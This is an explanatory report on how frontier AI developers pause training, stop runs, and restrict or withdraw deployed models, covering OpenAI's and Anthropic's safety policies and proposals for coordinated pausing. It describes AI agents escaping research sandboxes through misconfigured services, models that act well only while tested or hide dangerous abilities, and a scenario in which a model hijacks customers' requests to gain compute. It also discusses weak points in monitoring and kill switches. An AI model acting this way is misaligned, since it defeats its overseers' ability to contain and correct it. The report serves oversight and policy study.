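# Pausing frontier AI training and restricting access to models: commitments, contracts and operations

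## What can be paused, and what stopping involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability level of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models, use them in their own work and sell access to them. As the models improve, they also get better at dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as monitoring it, isolating it from the internet, training it to behave as intended and limiting who may use it. When safeguards lag behind capabilities, a developer can pause, which means stopping a stated activity temporarily and setting a condition for restarting it.

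In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and it did so again for 11 days from September. That year, Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These pauses affected quite different things, and the difference is hard to see without knowing how a developer makes and deploys a model.

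### From pretraining to the customer

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or improves a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* that pretraining can take months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips.

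In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software adjusts the weights according to scores for the attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so pausing only RL can still delay much progress. During RL, the model may also run code and use tools before anyone knows how reliably it behaves, a risk that is mostly absent from pretraining, where the model processes stored data.

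The developer evaluates the model between and after these stages by running it on tests of what it can do and how it behaves. Running a trained or partly trained model to produce outputs is called inference. An evaluation of hacking ability requires giving the model tools and something to attack, so it can go wrong in the same ways as RL.

Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. External deployment gives customers access through an app, through an API (a programming interface to which a customer's software sends requests), or through a cloud company that resells access from its own data centres. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research,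 OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model's own behaviour.

### Stopping a run, a job or a service

Training runs often stop, mostly because hardware breaks. When Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the system had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling pretraining performance. To deal with this, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state during training from which the run can restart.

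A checkpoint holds more than the weights. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), an account of training on the Aurora supercomputer, lists the weights, the optimizer states and the training step. The optimizer is the routine that adjusts the weights, and its states are typically running averages from earlier steps, which it needs to continue as before. The Aurora team keeps two checkpoints so that a failed save still leaves one good copy. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cut saving time to under ten seconds on models of up to 40 billion weights. Frontier models are larger, but even a save that took a hundred times as long would delay a planned stop by less than twenty minutes.

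An RL run has more parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide whose figures do not come from a frontier laboratory, describes a design with separate groups of machines for generating the model's attempts, scoring them and adjusting the weights. The generating and scoring machines hold no lasting state, so an abrupt stop loses only their unfinished work. The machines that adjust the weights need a checkpoint. In this design they save one every five to ten minutes, and the system keeps only the last three. The oldest is therefore at most half an hour old, which is enough to recover from a broken chip but not from a training problem discovered days later. To be able to go back further, a developer has to keep older copies deliberately, as the Aurora team did with some saved versions of its model.

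An RL run can be stopped by ending the job or by refusing its requests for model output, since the run cannot continue if the model produces no attempts. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's central stop mechanism, which uses the second method. Each research job that uses inference obtains an ID and sends it with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends a termination request with the ID, and after a delay of at most 35 seconds the engine denies every further request from that job. If Control Room fails, the engine denies all requests. OpenAI put the switch in the engine because research code is scattered and changes often, while the engine has few code paths.

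A switch of this kind has a limited reach. Pretraining makes no inference requests, so an operator must end that job directly. Refusing further output also doesn't stop a program that the model has already started on another machine, which keeps running until somebody kills it. And 35 seconds is short compared with the time people need, since an hour can pass before anyone presses the switch. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the staff on call then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they cannot, they must pause the training run or evaluation, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure.

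Stopping internal deployment means removing the model from the company's own tools and revoking credentials. These are the keys and tokens that employees use to access the model, and that the model uses to access code and servers when working for an employee. A pause can also be as small as one session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a session and lets the user decide whether to continue.

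To cut off external users, the developer removes the model from the app and answers API requests with an error. Ending access through a reseller takes an extra step, because the model runs in a partner's environment, possibly behind different safeguards. Customers' products may break when access ends, and some customers have a service level agreement (SLA), a contract term that promises measurable performance, such as uptime, and sets the remedy if that promise isn't met.

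After all this, the weights are still in storage and could be stolen. Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models partly for that reason, according to Mathur. An earlier version of its safety policy, version 2.2, went further, stating that Anthropic would delete the weights if it could not secure a model adequately even with interim measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the passage in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

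### Measures short of a full stop

A developer that hosts its own model can restrict it in many ways without shutting it down. In 2023, researchers compiled a toolkit of such changes to released models, which they called deployment corrections.

| Measure | What changes | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Each user or job can send fewer requests in a given time | Every function, at lower volume |
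| Removal of tools or internet access | The model can no longer run code, browse or reach outside systems | Text answers and work in a closed environment |
| Removal of a function | The service blocks one kind of output, such as working attack code | All other uses |
| Staged access | Only chosen users reach the model or some of its functions | Their use, under agreed controls |
| Fallback model | An older or weaker model takes over some or all requests | The service, with less ability |
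| Shutdown | The developer refuses all requests | Storage of the weights |

The rows address different dangers, so they do not form a simple scale of severity. A rate limit hampers someone who needs thousands of outputs but has little effect on someone who needs one. Staged access helps prevent misuse by strangers but does much less about the model's own conduct, because vetting users does not change how the model behaves. Anthropic's version 2.2 policy combined several rows by allowing the company to block responses or switch to a weaker model in one field as an interim measure, and to replace the model altogether if that was not enough.

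OpenAI cut off internet access when it restarted training in October, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its closed research environments, and some reached the live internet through software flaws and misconfigured services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It is easy to trust such a restriction too soon, so a developer that has removed a tool or a connection still has to test whether the model can get it back.

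### Released weights

Everything in the table depends on requests passing through computers that the developer or a contracted partner controls. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy, alter and run them without contacting the developer, so the developer has no requests to refuse or credentials to revoke. The developer can take down its own download page or change the licence for later versions, but existing copies keep working.

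The last practical chance to pause an open-weight model is before its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that once the weights are public, a developer cannot revise its design and training choices and can trace the spreading versions only to a limited extent. The framework therefore advises developers to judge a model by what it could do with its safeguards removed, and cites evidence that the gap between the protected and the stripped model widens as models grow. Theft has the same effect as publication, because deployment safeguards work only while the developer holds the weights securely, as METR's comparison points out.

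### Four questions about any pause

An announcement that a company has "paused training" leaves open what triggered the pause, who decided on it, what exactly stopped, and what the developer had to show before restarting.

A pause can be triggered by a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Developers set these thresholds in published policies known as safety frameworks. A pause can also follow an incident or simple caution, as with Anthropic's delay, which Amodei said no incident had prompted. Monitoring catches some of what thresholds miss, but many monitors rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Fortune notes research showing that this text does not always accurately explain why the model acts.

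Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions on deployment, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the outcome. Under the 30-minute rule, on-call staff can pause a run on their own. All these people belong to the developer or its parent body.

A pause usually covers less than the headline suggests. OpenAI's summer pause covered RL on its latest models intended for deployment, and the company wrote that this did not halt all research. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* lists three separate measures by Anthropic: a later start for training, a postponed general release of some advanced models, and limits on the internal use of one model. Smaller research projects continued.

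The evidence on restarting tends to be the thinnest. Before OpenAI restored internal access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. The test was sensible but narrow, because OpenAI graded its own results and, as it acknowledges, a replay may not reproduce the behaviour. Restart conditions can also add a lasting computing burden. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the inference it monitored.

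A hypothetical developer called Larkfield plans a 60-day RL run. Every five days, its evaluators copy the latest checkpoint into an isolated network and give the model ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company. Larkfield's framework sets the capability threshold at a 30% success rate, above which RL may continue only if monitors cover every job in which the model uses tools. The model succeeds once at day 25 and four times at day 30, which puts it above the threshold while monitors cover only half the jobs in which it uses tools.

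Ten attempts are too few to establish the model's true success rate, since a model with a true rate of 20% would still succeed three or more times in about a third of such tests. Larkfield's framework therefore treats any score at or above the threshold as a trigger for a provisional pause, which the safety lead on duty can order alone for 72 hours. She orders it that afternoon. The evaluators run another hundred attempts, of which 37 succeed, and the chief executive extends the pause until the restart conditions are met.

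The engineers save a checkpoint, end the RL job and give its machines to smaller experiments. Testing of the paused model continues in isolation, because there is no other way to find out whether the new safeguards work. 300 employees already use the day-25 checkpoint as a coding assistant. It succeeded only once when tested, but a model exactly at the threshold would do that badly about one time in seven, so Larkfield leaves the assistant running and cuts off its internet access while the evaluators test it again. Customers are unaffected because they use last year's model.

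Before it restarts the run, Larkfield requires monitors on every job with tools, a 95% detection rate on planted break-in attempts, and five straight days in which a team of testers fails to get out of the training environment. On the third day the testers get out through a logging service, so the engineers close that route and restart the five-day count. The run later resumes from the day-30 checkpoint, with the model just as good at breaking into networks as it was when the run stopped. If the monitors had fallen short, Larkfield could have kept those weights in storage, or gone back to day 25 and left out the tasks that had taught the model to break in.

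## 2023 to February 2026: written promises to pause training

Larkfield's staff knew what would trigger a pause and who could order one because the company had written it down beforehand. No real developer had published rules of that kind in March 2023, when people began signing *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange this quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit.

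The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The Decoder reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio. The number of signatories eventually reached 31,810.

No leading developer paused. A developer willing to do so would have had little guidance, because the letter included no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", no method of verification and no condition for restarting apart from the hope that the protocols would be ready. In *Coordinated pausing*, a paper published that September by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett judged that the letter had probably contributed to a backlash, because sceptics saw a gap between the warnings and what models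 could do. The Future of Life Institute later dropped the time limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

A developer can promise to stop if a future model turns out to be dangerous, without arguing over whether today's models are. Anthropic (2023) made such a promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a scale of AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of capabilities with containment measures to protect against the model's theft or escape, and deployment measures to govern its use.

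Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. "Scaling" covered improved algorithms as well as more computing power, so the pledge was not limited to a single training run. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the policy that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", and it repeated the point to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

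The containment rule could stop a training run even if Anthropic did not intend to release the model, because the company had to have the ASL-3 measures in place before it trained a model at that level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk.

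A promise to pause training is worth little if the company cannot afford to keep it. In the procedural part of version 1.0, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release. Meanwhile, its partners would keep the models they already had, which had passed their safety tests. This made a pause easier for customers, who would miss an expected upgrade but keep a working service. It helped Anthropic less, because the company would have to rely on revenue from ageing models while competitors released new ones. The policy did not specify any amount for the company to hold in reserve.

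The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. It added internal plans for pausing training and for restricting access to a released model in an emergency, along with exercises to rehearse them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contained the most specific pause rule. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it, the company would monitor the capabilities of any other model in pretraining. If such a model became comparably capable, Anthropic would pause that model's training until the security was in place and had proved sufficient.

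Over the same period, Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records:

- Version 2.0 replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also stretched the interval for assessing improvements made after training from three months to six.
- In the same version, the self-copying threshold became a "checkpoint" that called for more evaluation but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.
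- Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define the next safety level before reaching the current one.
- Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers whom ASL-3 security had to withstand. It took effect in May 2025, the month in which Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it had found that testing every three months took time away from developing better tests. But a company that sets both the threshold and the required safeguard can always avoid a pause by changing one of them, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it made a change to fix a problem or to avoid pausing.

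### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI adopted a similar policy within months of Anthropic. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI must have security controls in place while developing such a model and sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new forms of attack when given only a goal. In self-improvement, one test is whether the model produces a generation's worth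 of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model, because such a model could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure before any customer used it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so the framework's placeholder rule is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore writes the standard for ending its own pause and also judges whether it has met it. This became important in practice in 2026, when the company placed its model Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

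The Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives. The chief executive decides on its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

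The advisory group has less power than its place in this process suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can act without it. Under the framework, the group should also recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is sensible for small problems but creates a mild presumption against stopping a training run. If the chief executive wanted to continue against the group's advice, only the board could stop him, and only if it learned of the dispute in time.

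OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. According to the change log, OpenAI was giving less priority to safety drills and more to continuously testing its safeguards with simulated attacks. Such testing can show whether a safeguard works, but it does not give staff practice in halting a training run.

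### A pause by all developers at once

Both policies left a developer to stop alone, while its competitors carried on and perhaps discovered the same dangerous capability a few weeks later. Alaga and Schuett tried to solve this with a scheme in which one failed test would stop similar work everywhere. Support for the underlying idea was broad among specialists. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development upon detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme has five steps:

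1. **Evaluation.** Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Individual pause.** When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
3. **Notification and coordinated pause.** The developer informs the others directly, makes the result public or tells a third party that passes on the warning. The others then pause the same activities for their own similar models.
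4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the model, protects it against theft and studies why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and prepares controls for its eventual release.
5. **Resumption.** Work restarts when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this higher than the threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

The third step is the most radical, because a company's customers could lose access to a model after a competitor's model failed a test. The paper does not define which models count as "similar" or what score counts as failure. A broad definition of "similar" could halt the industry over one model, while a narrow one would let a developer continue after changing its model's architecture.

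Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | What binds developers | Who checks compliance | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
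| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator |

They consider the voluntary version the easiest to introduce and the least reliable. They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it could provide consistent tests and independent judgement without waiting for legislation. In the long run they want legal requirements, partly because they think a democratic institution should decide how to respond to a danger to the public. As an intermediate step, they propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, require its members to commit to pausing.

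Antitrust law is the most awkward obstacle to a joint pause. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Competitors who agree to stop developing and selling their best products risk scrutiny under both. A good motive may not protect them, because US courts may refuse to weigh the public benefits of an agreement they find anticompetitive.

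Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Developers could make their commitments independently, without discussing them, and an auditor could pass on warnings so that competitors never exchange plans. Developers could also avoid sharing commercially sensitive information, refrain from retaliating against companies that don't take part, and consult the authorities beforehand. Governments have granted antitrust exemptions in other industries for matters of public importance. Alaga and Schuett stress that they are not antitrust experts. Their safest option, independent commitments, avoids the appearance of a cartel but removes the assurance that everyone else will stop, which was the reason for coordinating.

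Verification is difficult even with a cooperative developer. An auditor may test one version of a model and the developer may release another. According to OpenAI's documentation, this happened with GPT-4. The auditor could compare the two versions' outputs on a secret set of questions, or a computing provider could check a digital fingerprint of the weights. Neither check helps for long if the developer keeps updating the model after release. Developers can also train a model to pass the known tests while its dangerous abilities remain.

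A pause could cost a developer millions or billions of dollars, so a developer that has signed an agreement might break it and pay the penalty. A company could also trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold back its rivals when it is ahead or to catch up when it is behind. Some safety techniques developed during a pause could also make models more capable, and improving algorithms on small models might lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when large training runs resume. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting data and computing power during a pause, but this would also slow safety research.

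They do see one benefit in how pausing affects incentives, because if any model's failure stops everyone, each developer has a reason to share safety methods with its competitors. That only holds if developers expect each other to report failures honestly, and a company that stands to lose billions by reporting a failure has a strong reason to look less closely for one.

### How much the frameworks promise

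By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development. Cohere has neither.

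The totals make the commitments look more alike than they are. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the wording of each, which ranges from a duty to stop to a remark that stopping is possible:

- Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and will wait until mitigation practices catch up.
- Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. A model that adds to a danger already available elsewhere might not qualify.
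- G42 separates the two cases: inadequate deployment safeguards restrict release, and inadequate security pauses further development.
- Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable for further development, and leaves the reader to infer that it would otherwise stop.
- Magic will halt development if it passes certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready.
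- NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without saying in that passage what would make a pause necessary.

METR's count is generous because it includes OpenAI's condition on deployment on the basis of powers that permit a halt but do not require one. These are the advisory group's power to find safeguards insufficient and the chief executive's power to decide.

Numerical thresholds do not necessarily make a promise stricter. xAI accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders cannot check the first score because the benchmark is internal, and a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass MASK. A vaguer phrase such as "sufficiently mitigate" could require much more, but only the developer can say when it has met that standard.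 The passages that METR quotes also contain much more detail about when to stop than about the evidence a developer would need to restart.

### Anthropic drops the unilateral pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions had required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safety measures Anthropic plans to carry out regardless of competitors from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. Of the second set, the company writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

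In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

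"Highly capable" here describes a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither promise applies to less capable models. Even for highly capable models, neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case but has not promised to.

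In place of the old rule, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the dangers that other developers already pose, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. This requirement is a real check on the chief executive, but it concerns the argument for proceeding and does not set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. The measures listed under governance do not include a financial plan for a pause or exercises in carrying one out.

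Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026), in the post that accompanied the new version, added three reasons from experience. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to establish that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that newer models are available before they finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention towards competitiveness.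 Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had said that meeting the strongest of its security standards for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and withdrawing a promise openly before it falls due has some merit. Some of its public explanations were simpler. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral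 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics replied that the pledge had been meant to withstand competitive pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. If Anthropic could not make such a commitment, other developers had less reason to try. Version 1.0 of the policy supports the critics, since Anthropic described its ASL-3 requirements there as "difficult, binding constraints". Outsiders also understood the pledge as binding. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level.

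The critics are right that Anthropic went back on its promise, even if its view of the race is correct. Version 1.0 of the policy allowed amendments, so Anthropic broke no procedural rule by changing it. But in 2023 it had ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, and in 2026 it made those companies' conduct central to its decision. OpenAI's exception at least requires confirmation that another developer has already acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its general pledge based on a forecast.

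The pledge had some effect while it lasted. In its review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic said the requirements had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. It also put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a cost it considered reasonable. The review mentions no training run that the policy stopped.

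## 2023 to 2025: plans for restricting a model already in use

Most promises in these frameworks concerned models that were still in training or not yet released. A developer also needs a plan for a model that passes its tests, goes on sale and then turns out to be dangerous. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed one adapted from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for attacks they may fail to prevent. The plan covers only models that the developer, or another company in the supply chain, still controls access to.

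### How a tested model becomes dangerous

Tests before release can miss dangers because the methods are young and nobody can try every use of a general-purpose model. Some dangers appear only when the model interacts with other software, real attackers or organisations that depend on it. Harm can also build up slowly, and a deceptive model might detect a test and behave well until the test ends.

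A released model can become more capable, too. Users find better ways of prompting it, connect it to tools, or build agents, which are programs that have the model plan and carry out a task in many steps. The developer's small updates add to the risk if the developer doesn't put them through the same checks as a new model. These improvements can arrive much faster than a new base model, which takes months to develop.

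O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented Company A, which raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. The old limit had forced agents to stop a few minutes into each hour, so raising it makes them practical. Journalists later discover that opposition forces are using them to destabilise a small country's government. Company A restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers, such as emergency services. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other restrictions, it lifts the limit again. Nobody retrained the model, so testing the model alone could easily have missed the danger.

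### Twenty measures in five groups

The paper lists twenty corrections, which fall into five groups.

| Group | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on particular users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only approved ones | OpenAI blocked access to its service from Italy |
| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Company A restores its hourly limit |
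| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, withdraw customers' ability to retrain it, or restrict how independently it acts | A filter stops the model from giving out viral genome sequences |
| Limits on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version, or cut off tools and web browsing | A developer bans use of its model in self-driving cars |
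| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output |

A developer can combine these, for example by letting outside auditors retrain a model while denying that function to everyone else. Some measures are weaker than they sound. Training a model on human feedback can steer it away from dangerous answers, but as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, the underlying ability remains.

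Limiting access to approved users can also fail. In another scenario, a rival's powerful model leaks, and people use it to write prompts that get past Company C's filters. Company C's model then gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open to approved customers but realises that attackers could use the leaked model to hack into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

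Shutdown is the measure most likely to harm customers. The withdrawals of Tay and of Galactica, a science model that Meta took down after three days, show little about how much harm to expect, because neither model had been available long enough for many people to depend on it.

### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They want one part of the company to be responsible for the whole process, and suggest a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock.

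During preparation, the developer works out how its model could cause a catastrophe and which events should trigger a correction. In one example involving biological weapons, the team calls an emergency meeting if there is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Safety-critical customers keep access to the model, and everybody else moves to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem.

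A written plan names the people who will respond to an incident, including security staff, model developers, lawyers, communications staff and outside experts. They train for incidents that are likely or especially harmful. Because some incidents won't match any scenario, the training also covers general severity levels and temporary measures to use while they investigate.

The plan must also specify who can act. The developer should automate a correction where a person would be too slow, such as by filtering out instructions for making a pathogen. For other decisions, it could give several people the power to stop the service, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can halt the line by pulling a cord. O'Brien and colleagues describe this approach but let developers decide who should have the power.

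Monitoring requires repeatedly testing updated models and automatically scanning their inputs and outputs. Reports from users, outside researchers and journalists help find problems that these checks miss. Analysts separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless activity, such as authorised security tests, and pass serious cases to the chief information security officer. Staff learn to ignore alerts when too many are false, so the paper recommends a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

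In the execution stage, the team alerts the authorities and other developers, judges the severity of the incident and tries to contain it. Disabling an account may be enough. If the user has already spread a pathogen design, it is too late to contain that design, but restricting access may still prevent another. Repairing the model takes longer, because engineers must check that the repair works and hasn't caused new faults. Meanwhile, customers who use the model for safety-critical work switch to a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators.

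A third scenario tests these arrangements at night. A user asks Model D to develop a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, the model intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with parts of its own task. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of its responses have nothing to do with what customers asked, and the share rises to 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit closes the service to all but essential users when customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the night team has concluded that there was a hack but does not know that the model is responsible. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without further approval.

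The automatic limit has a weakness in this scenario. People see only a tenth of the stray responses, because software handles the rest. Even if people complained about every stray response they saw, complaints would not reach 3% until the stray share had doubled to 30%.

Recovery starts with deciding whether to restore the model. The paper sets an extremely high bar for restoring a model that could cause a catastrophe, and recommends testing the repair with outside auditors. Staff notify customers, starting with the most critical, and consider refunds. They then investigate the root cause and why their original list of threats did not include it. The paper sets no deadlines for any of the four stages, so a developer could adopt the whole plan and still respond slowly.

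### Why developers hesitate

A developer that withdraws a model loses revenue during the interruption, and some customers may never return. Breaking customers' products can damage the developer's reputation, and customers may sue if the contract did not allow the withdrawal. In some industries, a sudden stop could cause deaths. These harms grow as more people build on a model, so a withdrawal that is easy in the first week may be very hard a year later.

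Competition adds to the reluctance, because a less careful rival can take the customers and an open-weight model may soon offer the same dangerous ability anyway. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that competition will lead companies to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on fixing problems afterwards.

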